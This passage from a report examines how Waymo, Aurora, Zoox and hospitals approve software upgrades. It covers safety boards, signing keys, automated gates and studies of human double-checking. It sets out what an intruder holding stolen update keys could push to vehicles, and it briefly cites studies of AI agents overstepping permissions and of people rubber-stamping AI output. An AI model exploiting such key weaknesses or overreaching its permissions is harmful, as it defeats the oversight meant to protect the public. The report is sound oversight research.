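The process criteria can stop a release whose test scores look good. For example, if a risk remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it, Waymo opens an "escalated issue" that needs its own review and approval within a set time.

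No criterion formally outranks the others, and the board weighs the results together rather than simply counting passes. If it required all twelve, and a good release had an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, only 54% of good releases would get through. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom amounts to an unreasonable risk. Single events have nevertheless blocked an entire deployment and restricted a service already running, but the paper gives no details of either case.

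Because the board weighs everything together, it can overrule a misleading test or dismiss a correct warning. An outsider would need the targets and the results to tell which it had done. Favarò and colleagues leave the targets out because they think industry and regulators should first agree on which measurements to use. That is a good reason not to propose Waymo's targets as a standard for everyone, but it doesn't prevent Waymo from publishing them.

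Waymo also tests new criteria before relying on them. Reviewers usually receive a new method's results for information only at first, and Waymo adds the method to the formal review after staff from several departments have gained confidence in it. This resembles shadow deployment, except that Waymo is evaluating the test instead of the software.

### Approval with limits

When the Safety Board approves a release, it also decides how Waymo may use it. The board can adjust four things:

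- the operational design domain, for example by leaving out dense fog;
- the pace of the rollout across the fleet and in each city;
- the maximum number of miles the fleet may drive;
- how those miles are split between cities, since the same software may face heavier rain in one than in another.

An invented example shows how much the mileage limit can matter. Suppose the board expects a release to cause 0.5 injury crashes per million miles but can't rule out a rate of two. If the fleet drives two million miles a week, the worst case is four injury crashes a week. With a limit of 250,000 miles a week, the worst case is one every two weeks. The board can raise the limit once the crash rate in early driving matches the prediction.

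These limits make approvals hard to count. A researcher who recorded only whether Waymo approved each release would treat a release to 20 cars in one city the same as a release to the whole fleet.

Other teams at Waymo review whether the company is ready to support the release. If the release adds freeways, for instance, staff must be able to handle a car that breaks down there. After launch, Waymo monitors for new risks through its field safety programme and can suspend some or all of the service in response.

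### Can an internal board be independent?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written widely on self-driving vehicle safety, doubts that a company can reliably judge its own product. In *Independence and Safety*, he imagines an assessor who works for the head of engineering. The head gets a large bonus if the assessor signs off on time, and will fire and replace one who refuses. Everyone further up faces similar pressure, including a chief executive who needs an on-time launch to unlock the next round of funding. Even an assessor who isn't threatened may hold stock options that will be worth millions only if the company meets its deadline.

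Koopman is writing about robotaxi companies in general and offers no evidence that anyone at Waymo has faced such threats, but his point about incentives applies to any board of senior employees. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he similarly warned Congress that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety.

Koopman considers a safety review independent only if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular result. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has a weaker requirement. At its strictest level, the reviewer must come from a different department, but may still have a financial interest in the result through company stock options.

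Favarò and colleagues say that certified safety experts who did not develop or run the evaluation methods write Waymo's safety case, and that another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This should help catch mistakes that the owners of a method can't see in their own work. It offers less protection against pressure from the employer, because the internal reviewer also works for Waymo. These experts also examine whether Waymo's process is sound, while the Safety Board decides on each release.

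Waymo (2025) also announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, in which staff give cars information about confusing situations. For the safety case programme, the auditors read policy documents and interviewed employees to check that they followed the policies. They found that the programme met an international standard, ISO 15026-2, and the best practices of AVSC, an industry consortium. For remote assistance, they also spent several days watching the operation.

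An audit like this makes it more likely that Waymo follows its published procedure. But the auditors examined how Waymo builds and manages safety cases, and the announcement doesn't mention any power to refuse a release. Faulty software can also get through a sound process. In December 2025, a month after the announcement, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem.

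Koopman would prefer companies to require a positive independent assessment before each release. Managers who wanted to launch on time would then have a reason to fix faults so that the assessor could honestly approve the release. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) suggests that regulators ask whether a company's safety case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors. Under either proposal, an assessor paid by the company may still have an incentive to be lenient in order to be hired again. Koopman notes that for life-critical systems, the safety standard UL 4600 requires an outside body to accredit the assessor's independence. If a company releases software every few weeks, the assessor would have to work quickly or approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does.

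### How Aurora, Zoox and other developers compare

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar final authority for self-driving trucks, a Safety Review Board that reviews every release decision and can demand more work before it signs. Its members are the heads of areas such as software, hardware and operations, and the chief executive is ultimately accountable for safety. Before a truck may drive without a human on board, Aurora must "close" its safety case, which means finding enough evidence for each claim in it. According to Aurora, employees called Safety Case Leads judge that evidence and can ask for more. If testing shows that a requirement isn't met, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk or have the board accept it.

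Koopman's objection applies directly to this board, because the head of software helps decide whether the software is ready. But the head of software may also understand its faults best, so removing them could make the board's decisions worse. One compromise would be to let the head of software give evidence but not vote.

Aurora commissioned its own TÜV SÜD audit in 2024. Over two months, the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees. They concluded that Aurora's safety management system was effective, but again they didn't judge a particular release. Aurora also meets monthly with an outside Safety Advisory Board, whose five members in 2025 included a former head of NHTSA. Aurora says the board offers an external perspective. Koopman suggests asking whether such boards can veto a release, and nothing in Aurora's description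 suggests that this one can. Truck makers aren't on the Safety Review Board either, although one of them got Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat in 2025.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, designs its own vehicles, writes their software and runs the fleet. Zoox (2026) calls its approval step "safety clearance". Before any safety-relevant software release, hardware change or change in operations, staff estimate how many miles the fleet would drive per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate adds the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the people who support it, and must meet targets that Zoox derives from human crash data.

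Waymo and Zoox disagree about whether different kinds of risk can be added up into one figure. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet do this in a fully quantitative way, so Waymo's board combines the risks by judgement. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox vice president Qi Hommes says, "We add all the risk up." Zoox's method makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad result, but the total is only as good as the estimates that go into it. Zoox accepts that the figure can't cover rare emergencies, so the software must also do at least as well as normal human drivers in a separate set of simulated emergencies.

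Hommes says three million miles of driving give Zoox high confidence in its predictions, which may be true for minor collisions but not for deaths. American traffic kills about one person per 80 million miles. If a fleet drove three million miles without a death, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it kills fewer than about one person per million miles. Zoox's estimate of fatal crashes must therefore come almost entirely from simulation and analysis.

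The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox doesn't publish how much safer than a human its robotaxis must be, or the figure they currently reach. Neither Zoox's summary of the framework nor the Axios article identifies the person or board that gives clearance. So the public knows roughly what Zoox calculates, but not who could refuse a release that met the targets or approve one that narrowly missed them.

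A recall report published by NHTSA (2025) shows that a software fix can pass safety clearance within days. Zoox paused all its driverless cars after an incident in April 2025 that hurt nobody. On 10 April, it found that the fault occurred only above 40 miles per hour and resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds. The next day it had a software fix, which it tested in simulation and in cars with human drivers. The fix passed safety clearance on 15 April. A company can hardly collect much road evidence in four days, but Zoox limited the harm from waiting by restricting speeds first.

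Two other developers have published less detail. Waabi's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2023) describes a single Safety Committee that makes all safety decisions, including final sign-off, and can delegate approvals during development to individuals. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) also refers to a Safety Review Board. At Waymo, Aurora and Waabi, an internal group gives final approval.

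### Making vehicles obey the decision

Developers digitally sign approved software so that a vehicle can reject a release that a board refused but an employee or a hacker sent out anyway. The signer uses a secret key, and the vehicle uses a matching public key to check who signed the software and that nobody has altered it since. Aurora, for example, signs its software and has its trucks check each update before using it.

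Uptane is an open framework for securing software updates to road vehicles, and *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a paper on vehicle updates, describes it as the current industry standard. It is unclear whether Waymo, Aurora or Zoox uses it. Uptane relies on two servers. The Image repository stores the software, and people approve new files there with keys kept offline, perhaps on a USB stick in a safe. The Director repository automatically selects the version each vehicle should install, so its keys must be online. The vehicle's main computer installs an update only if the information from both servers matches.

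Each server has four signing roles:

- Targets signs the details of each software file, including a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
- Snapshot signs a record of which files the server has released together.
- Timestamp signs a notice of whether anything is new.
- Root signs the list of keys that vehicles should trust, and can revoke a stolen one.

Some roles need several signatures, which is k-of-n approval carried out by machines. Uptane's deployment guide suggests requiring at least five signatures if eight administrators hold Root keys, and three of four for Targets on the Image repository. It recommends fewer signatures for roles that can do less damage, such as one of two for Timestamp, so that losing a key doesn't stop all updates.

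With these thresholds, a thief who stole one Root key, or one of the carmaker's offline Targets keys, couldn't approve anything. A stolen supplier key is more dangerous, because one signature may be enough to approve software for that supplier's parts. To put malicious brake software into cars, the thief would still have to break into the Image repository to publish it and into the Director to select it.

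The Director's online keys are easier to steal. Requiring several of them wouldn't help, because anyone who took over the server could use them all. The intruder couldn't get new software past a computer that checks both servers, but could choose a combination of genuine versions that don't work together. Some smaller computers in the car check only the Director's signature, so they depend on the main computer to make the full check. After a break-in, the carmaker can use its Root keys to replace the stolen ones. Uptane suggests that the carmaker also consider having dealers inspect the cars.

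Protection against hackers can make it harder to roll back an unsafe update. Uptane normally blocks the installation of older versions, because an attacker might use one to bring back a known security hole. If a new driving model turns out to be dangerous, the carmaker may therefore have to approve the old one again with its offline keys. If that takes three people with keys in three different safes, the company should practise the procedure before an emergency.

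Signatures also can't show that software is safe. Uptane doesn't protect against malicious code that gets into a package before the authorised people sign it, and a car would accept a badly trained model if it had valid signatures. A valid signature doesn't prove that the safety board approved the release either, unless someone who answers to the board controls a key required for signing.

Uptane has an option that requires several separate roles to sign the same software. A company could make safety one of those roles, and its vehicles would then reject any update the head of safety hadn't signed. Giving that person one of four interchangeable keys wouldn't provide this veto, because the other three holders could sign without them.

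### Whether an operator can refuse

By default, Uptane lets only the carmaker decide which updates go to which vehicles. Dealers, mechanics, owners and fleet managers have no say. But the carmaker can share control with a large customer, such as a rental company or an army.

In the arrangement that Uptane expects to be more common, the fleet runs its own Director and decides which software versions its vehicles install and when. It can postpone or refuse any update, but it can only install software the carmaker has signed.

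Alternatively, the carmaker and the fleet can each run a Director, and the vehicle's main computer waits until both agree. This approval in series would suit the US government's demand to approve material changes to AI systems that the military relies on. A hacker who took over one Director couldn't choose a dangerous combination of versions, but either party could delay an urgent fix by failing to answer. A carmaker can also let a customer propose a different set of updates, and the two can then exchange proposals up to a fixed number of times.

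An operator's option to refuse an update matters only when the developer and the operator are different organisations. Zoox runs its own fleet, so no separate operator can refuse its updates. Aurora sells its system to trucking companies, but its Safety Review Board consists of Aurora's own leaders, so a customer that wanted a veto would need to get one by contract.

Robot customers who can postpone an update can't always refuse it. inVia's warehouse customers agree to a weekly installation window but aren't described as having a vote on what is installed. The technology to let customers refuse updates already exists. Uptane lists Torizon, a service for industrial devices that run Linux, among the products that use its framework. The device-software company Foundries.io uses a related system. According to its guide *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, the customer's administrator owns a signing key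 and keeps it offline, and releases to devices in service need two signatures. Foundries.io's customer would usually be a robot's maker, but the maker could give a hospital a key in much the same way.

The hospital's delivery robots could then install the faster navigation model only after both the vendor and the hospital had signed it. Uptane allows different signing rules for different files, so the vendor could still send out security fixes without waiting for the hospital's risk manager to sign them. The hospital would have to check which files contain the speed limit and the passing distance. If those limits were in a settings file that the vendor could sign alone, the vendor could make the robots faster without the hospital's signature.

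## What controlled experiments show

Company documents describe the gates a release must pass but rarely show which faults the gates miss. Experimenters can measure this by planting faults in release candidates and counting how many the gates catch. Researchers have done this with automated gates for a simulated robot arm. Others have tested whether nurses, or students flying a simulated aircraft, notice planted errors. Nobody appears to have run such a test on people who approve robot upgrades.

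### Automated gates on a simulated arm

In the most directly relevant experiment, Qin and colleagues gave a robot arm in a physics simulator three skills: grasping an object, aligning it with a slot or tray, and placing it. Before a new version of a skill could replace the old one, software compared the two in four ways.

| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the rest of the robot still use the skill? | The new version expects its inputs in a different format |
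| Policy | Do the existing safety rules cover everything it may do? | It asks for direct control of the motors |
| Behaviour | Are its success, speed, retries, rule violations and anomalies within expected limits? | It succeeds more often but keeps retrying when it should stop |
| Recovery | Can the robot still stop safely or return to the old version? | It lacks the code that rollback needs |

The checks have different consequences for a version that fails. A version that fails the interface check is rejected immediately, and one that fails the policy check is rejected unless a reviewer is allowed to consider it. A version that fails the behaviour check can stay in testing. One with weak recovery can go into service, but only under monitoring that can roll it back.

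The procedure has seven stages. The software registers the candidate, runs the four checks, tests the candidate in isolation (the "sandbox") and then runs it in shadow mode beside the old version. If the candidate passes, it takes control of the arm while the software continues to monitor it. In the last stage, the software rolls the candidate back if its behaviour drifts and records what happened. Up to activation, this is approval in series, and every approval is automated.

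For each skill, the researchers wrote six good versions and eight faulty ones, 42 in all. They compared the gates with two simpler policies: never upgrading, and installing every new version immediately. They ran each policy 15 times under different random conditions, with six rounds of upgrades per run.

| Result in the final round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Gated upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
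| Tasks completed successfully | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Trials that broke or nearly broke a safety rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The gates clearly prevented unsafe upgrades. Only one new version arrives per round, so the 60% is consistent with nine of the 15 runs. Under immediate upgrading, the rate had already reached 100% in round four, which suggests that the rate depended mostly on which candidate happened to arrive and didn't climb steadily.

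The benefit of upgrading is much less clear. Immediate upgrades raised task success by 7.4 percentage points and gated upgrades raised it by 1.9, so the gates kept about a quarter of the average gain, although Qin and colleagues say the gates preserved most of it. Even the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance, because results varied a good deal between runs and the margin of error is about three points either way if the runs are treated as independent. The difference between gated and immediate upgrades wasn't statistically significant either, and the researchers estimate they would need 25 to 30 runs to measure it reliably.

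An arm that never upgraded was just as safe, so in this experiment the argument for gates over freezing the software depends on that 1.9-point difference. The simulation didn't include the security holes and known faults that freezing the software would leave unfixed in a real hospital.

### Which faults the gates caught

The four checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty versions before any further testing and passed all 18 good ones. But the researchers planted the same eight faults in each of the three skills, and each fault got identical scores in all three, so the checks effectively caught six faults out of eight.

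The two versions that got through had mild faults. One raised the anomaly rate by four percentage points, below the five-point alarm threshold, and the other slightly weakened the robot's ability to recover. Qin and colleagues say later stages caught both. They had planned to include two serious recovery faults per skill, but the screening results list these mild cases instead. In the published scores, the recovery check never blocks a version by itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether that check works.

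Small changes in the thresholds had large effects. Loosening them by 10% cut the share of faulty versions blocked from 75% to 37.5%. Tightening them by 10% blocked every faulty version without blocking any good ones. This was possible only because the good versions had almost perfect scores, between 0.997 and 0.999 out of 1. A real upgrade that improves a robot usually changes its behaviour too, and a strict check might not reliably distinguish it from a bad one.

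A more serious problem is that the researchers designed the faults to match the checks. They built checks for interfaces, permissions and behaviour, then planted faults of each kind. They acknowledge this and suggest using faults that arise by themselves in training, as when a robot learns to score well without doing the task. The hospital robot's new navigation model might, for example, steer it too close to people on crutches, and none of the four checks would detect this unless somebody had thought to measure it.

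### Shadow deployment and rollback

Shadow mode found problems that sandbox testing missed. In a typical run, the sandbox produced 48 warnings: 24 about safety rules, 18 about stalled movements and six about weak recovery. Shadow mode added 17 more about safety rules and all eight about excessive retries. Overall, about 40% of the warnings came only from shadow mode. One faulty version can set off several warnings, so this doesn't mean that 40% of bad upgrades would have been missed without it. The "live" inputs also came from the simulator, which is more predictable than a real hospital corridor.

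Automated review in the physics simulator took two to five seconds per candidate, which nearly eliminates the delay that makes a long chain of human approvers a problem. Shadow deployment on a real robot can't be that fast, because the robot has to wait for relevant situations to occur. If it meets two patients on crutches a day, a week of shadow running yields only 14 encounters.

Qin and colleagues tested rollback by activating new versions and then disturbing the arm with sensor noise, delayed motors, unfamiliar object positions, or all of these together. Rollback restored safe operation in about 191 of 240 attempts (79.6%), and the rate was close to 80% for every kind of disturbance. The other attempts failed even though the simulator can instantly return the arm to a safe position. A real arm might be harder to return because it could be holding something or pressing against a person.

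Rollback also needs something to trigger it. Qin and colleagues, in the companion paper on controlling robots while they work, report that their monitor detected 61.3% of violations during execution. If both figures applied to the same robot, only about half of the problems that appeared after activation would end in a successful rollback. This estimate is rough at best because it combines two separate simulations, but it gives approvers a reason not to approve an upgrade on the assumption that they can always undo it.

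### How many good upgrades the gates refused

The paper sometimes uses "false accept rate" to mean the share of good versions refused, as in the screening test. Immediate upgrading, which activates every version, has a "false accept rate" of 100% in one table and 0% in another.

Qin and colleagues also tested the gates under three deployment profiles: a relaxed one for simulation, a stricter one for a real robot, and the strictest for a robot that shares its space with people. All three tests took place in the simulator. The gates caught every faulty version under each profile, but they also appear to have refused more than half of the good versions, and more as the profile got stricter. The paper reports false accept rates of 54.4%, 58.9% and 64.4%, which only make sense as the share of good versions refused (49, 53 and 58 out of 90).

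If that is right, the gates rejected more than half of the good upgrades even in their most relaxed setting. Of the 80 beneficial and 20 harmful upgrades in the earlier example, the strictest profile would admit about 28 beneficial ones and no harmful ones, compared with 72 and 4 for a single approver. The strictest profile would be better than the single approver only if admitting a harmful upgrade were more than about 11 times as bad as rejecting a beneficial one. That may well be true for a heavy robot among frail patients, but probably not for one that works in a locked storeroom.

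The researchers also estimated what each stage contributes. They calculate that 6.2% of activated versions would have behaved unsafely without shadow deployment, 10.4% without monitoring, 12.5% without the sandbox, and 16.7% with only the interface and policy checks. They worked these figures out from records of the full procedure rather than by running the arm with a stage missing, so the figures can't show how the system might behave differently without that stage. In one place, they say they reran two of the variants and got results within two points, but in another they list rerunning the same two as future work. The estimates are plausible but closer to predictions than to experimental results.

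No human approver took part in the experiment. The strictest profile requires approval for risky activations, but this requirement was a rule in the software, and no person read a test report. The model also left out slow approvals and shared authority, so the experiment can't show whether requiring two approvers is better than requiring one.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Hospitals have tested that question with medicines. In a double check, which is a small-scale form of approval in series, two nurses examine a dose, and either can stop it before it reaches the patient.

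Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treating a simulated adult with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers assigned 21 pairs to double-check medicines and 22 to single-check them, and planted two errors: a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

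Pairs assigned to double-check caught the wrong vial every time, compared with 54% of the time for pairs assigned to single-check. The wrong dose was much harder to catch. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed it, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. With so few pairs, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if double-checking made no difference. Four of the single-checking pairs double-checked anyway, which may have made the two groups' results more alike.

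Pfeiffer (2020) helps explain the difference between the two errors. Pfeiffer defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. Noticing that a prescribed dose is wrong for a patient's weight takes critical thinking, and a second person who only compares labels won't catch the error. Upgrade approvals involve both tasks. Anyone careful can confirm that the version number on the robot matches the one in the test report, but deciding whether 50 centimetres is a safe distance from a patient on crutches takes critical thinking, and a second signature may add much less to that decision.

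A larger trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, appeared in March 2026. It tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who worked in pairs and tried both methods in random order. When they double-checked, each nurse was supposed to examine the dose separately. Across 1,160 doses, they had 640 chances to catch a planted error.

The last column shows what a simple theory predicts, for comparison with the real pairs in the trial. If two nurses each worked as well as one nurse alone and made mistakes independently, a pair would miss an error only when both nurses missed it.

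| Nurses | Errors caught by one | Errors caught by two | Prediction for two independent nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Pairs of nurses caught about a third of the errors that a single nurse missed, whereas the theory predicts two thirds. Some of the shortfall is probably due to errors that almost anyone would miss. Experienced pairs came close to the prediction, but less experienced pairs did no better than one nurse alone, and their apparent drop from 73% to 67% could be chance.

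The researchers found evidence of social loafing, the shirking that Sagan warned about among guards. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a double check. The order of approvers makes no difference in the simple arithmetic, but it may matter if going first makes people less careful. A hospital might do better to have its most experienced approver go first, or to ask everyone for a verdict at the same time.

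Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The trial mainly measured errors caught and time taken, so it doesn't establish how often a second nurse stops a correct dose. To judge an approval rule for upgrades, we need to know how often it blocks good upgrades as well as how often it stops bad ones.

Evidence from real wards is weaker. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduced harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checks work better than single ones.

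*Independent Double Checks*, from the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices, is more favourable to double checks. It cites studies in which a second person caught up to 95% of errors, and recommends double checks for a few high-risk tasks. But it also cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a good double check. Three quarters preferred to check together, which can easily lead both people to make the same mistake.

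The Institute for Safe Medication Practices warns that a second check works less well when something outside the person causes the error, such as two drugs with nearly identical labels. The second nurse reads the same label as the first and can make the same mistake. Similarly, a vendor's test report can mislead everyone who reads it.

A checker's instructions may matter more than the number of checkers. In a simulation that ISMP describes, a second nurse caught 15% of cases where the medicine was for the wrong patient when using an ordinary checklist, and 80% when using one with an instruction to verify the patient's identity. An approval form for the hospital robot could likewise have a field for the closest distance at which the new model passed a person on crutches, instead of one for whether the safety testing is satisfactory.

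### When an automated aid is wrong

People who approve robot software usually see the results of automated tests first. This can lead to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid raised overall correct responses from about 84 in 100 to 89. But it gave no prompt for six events, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

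A follow-up experiment tested whether a second person would help. Its 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure. Skitka (2000) reports the same conclusion in *Automation bias and errors*.

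The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Because participants varied so much, it could easily have failed to detect a reduction of about 0.7 missed events. But if the second person had watched as carefully as the first and made independent mistakes, crews would have missed only about 0.6 events instead of 1.85, and the experiment should have detected a difference that large. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A safety officer with time to study an upgrade and the power to refuse it might be more useful.

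Telling students to verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce the number of wrong ones they followed, whether the reminder came in training or as the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students whose training explained automation bias itself followed 2.6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. For an upgrade approver, such an event would be like a fault that the automated tests didn't cover.

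### People who approve what AI proposes

Newer experiments test similar decisions with AI agents and software instead of robots. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some people wrote rules in advance about what an AI agent could do, while others approved its actions case by case. The advance rules resemble the FDA's plans for medical devices, which list permitted changes.

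The people who wrote rules blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Under their rules, 148 such actions went ahead, and the user had approved 133 of them when the agent asked. Of the 140 rules, 114 told the agent to ask later instead of deciding in advance. A firm rule could have worked well in some cases. For example, a ban on using private data would have blocked every unwanted action of that kind and no necessary one. In a contract for hospital robots, a clause saying that the vendor will "consult the hospital about speed increases" would probably do little, while a limit of 1.0 metre per second would establish in advance which increases are allowed.

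AI can also help people review changes, but it may distract them. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers looked for problems in software. Those who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that the AI reviews increased the number of minor problems developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviewers of 2026 are much stronger than the ones tested. Better reviews would leave fewer problems for people to miss, but people might also trust them more.

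Several different AI reviewers can catch more errors than one can. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Reviewers of a vendor's report on an upgrade might similarly overlook a missing test. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could also accumulate as reviewers are added. A hospital that refused every upgrade that any one of several AI reviewers objected to might refuse nearly all of them.

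Data from working software teams cover far more decisions but are harder to interpret. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports on more than 535,000 software changes that went through an automated gate. These changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the gate is meant to select low-risk changes, so these changes should have caused fewer incidents no matter who approved them.

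People may also pay less attention at work than in an experiment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that another person formally reviewed about 80% of software changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes made with AI, and it was below 30% for changes from people who run fleets of AI agents. Reviewers also wrote far fewer comments per line of code in June 2026 than in early 2024, on both kinds of change. A company that requires a human signature on each robot upgrade could see the same decline as upgrades become more frequent.

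### An experiment with both gates and people

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most experiments on oversight for using artificial tasks and indirect measures.

For robots, the most useful experiment would have people review upgrades that an automated gate has already passed. In the earlier example, one person working alone would approve four of the 20 harmful upgrades. A gate that blocks three quarters of them would leave five, and a person who judged those as well as before would approve only one. But if the person trusted the gate's "pass" as often as the students followed their aid's wrong instructions, about 2.7 would get through, which is fewer than the four without the gate but well above the one its designers expected.

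Experimenters could start with a set of navigation models for a delivery robot, some better than the current one and some worse. At least some of the models' faults should come from real training failures rather than being designed to suit the approval process. The experimenters would then test every model, including those the approvers rejected, in a corridor with dummies on crutches to find out which upgrades were wrongly rejected.

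Participants would work under one of three rules: one approver decides, all three must agree, or two of three are enough. They would be told the rule, because people may be less careful when they know others will check. Each would record a private verdict before seeing anyone else's, so the experimenters could tell whether a rule changed how carefully people looked or only how their votes were combined.

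They should also vary what the approvers see. Some might get only the gate's verdict, some the full test results, and some a chance to drive the robot themselves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a good model for this. In it, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to approve an AI agent's actions, using one of four displays. Two displays contained the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around their combined consequences, so comparing the two isolates the effect of layout.

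Such an experiment would be affordable. If a single approver passes 20% of harmful upgrades and a two-of-three panel passes about 10%, the experimenters would need roughly 220 decisions on harmful upgrades under each rule to detect the difference reliably. If each panel judged six harmful upgrades among a larger number of good ones, that would take about 37 panels per rule, or around 260 people for all three rules. They would need more people because decisions by the same panel tend to be similar, and more still to compare the different kinds of evidence. Harmful upgrades should also be fairly rare in the set, because people who expect half the upgrades to be dangerous will check more carefully than a hospital manager who has approved 30 safe ones in a row.

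## What public records show about upgrades that were admitted

Until someone runs such an experiment, public filings are the best evidence about real approvals. They record when a regulator allowed a change or when a company fixed its software, but they seldom include refusals. A quick approval may also mean only that the case was easy.

### Two approvals in series in California

Before Waymo can charge for driverless rides in a new part of California, it needs approval from the DMV and then from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). It requests the CPUC's approval by filing an advice letter. The dates below come from the CPUC's decisions on Waymo's three latest letters: *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

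| What changed | DMV approval | Advice letter | Commission approval | Delay after DMV approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area: parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 days |
| Area: more of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 days |
| Area and vehicle: San Diego, Sacramento and other places; the new Ojai vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 266 days |

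Waymo accounted for some of this delay. It took eight days to file its letter in 2024, nine in 2025 and 68 for the latest expansion, or about a quarter of that expansion's 266 days. The commission's staff then took 42, 54 and 198 days to approve the letters. In the slowest case, staff asked for more information 93 days after Waymo filed. Waymo answered within two weeks, and staff approved the letter 91 days after that.

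The wait delayed only paid driverless rides, since the DMV had already allowed the cars on the roads. The filings don't show when Waymo was ready to carry passengers in San Diego or Sacramento, so riders may have lost much less than 266 days of service.

Opposition doesn't explain the differences in decision time. The 2024 letter drew five protests and got the fastest decision, while the 2025 letter drew none and took 12 days longer. Two organisations protested in 2026. San Diego's transit agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, and wanted local governments to have a say. Staff dismissed all seven protests because they raised matters outside the review, which covers only whether the passenger safety plan meets the commission's requirements. The DMV is responsible for whether the cars can drive safely.

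The two approvals come one after the other, but the DMV and the commission check different things. The commission's staff don't look for driving faults, so they can't catch ones the DMV missed. While the staff were considering the 2026 letter, Waymo notified NHTSA of two recalls, over flooded roads and freeway construction zones, but the commission's decision doesn't mention them.

In the second review, Waymo had to explain how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders when the service breaks down. San Diego's transit agency had cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco in its protest. Staff formally rejected the protest, but it may have prompted the question about breakdowns. Staff found Waymo's answers satisfactory, and their decision doesn't record any resulting change to Waymo's procedures.

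Opponents of the 2024 expansion also asked the commissioners to review the staff's decision. The commissioners upheld it 111 days later, and Waymo could carry paying passengers in the meantime. This kind of appeal delays the company much less than a veto before launch would, but it leaves the public at risk if the objection is right.

### What the permits left to Waymo

None of the three expansions was a change of software. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), the driving conditions that the DMV had approved by March 2025 included freeways, rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, and excluded only widespread snow or ice. The November 2025 amendment changed the area but not these conditions, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

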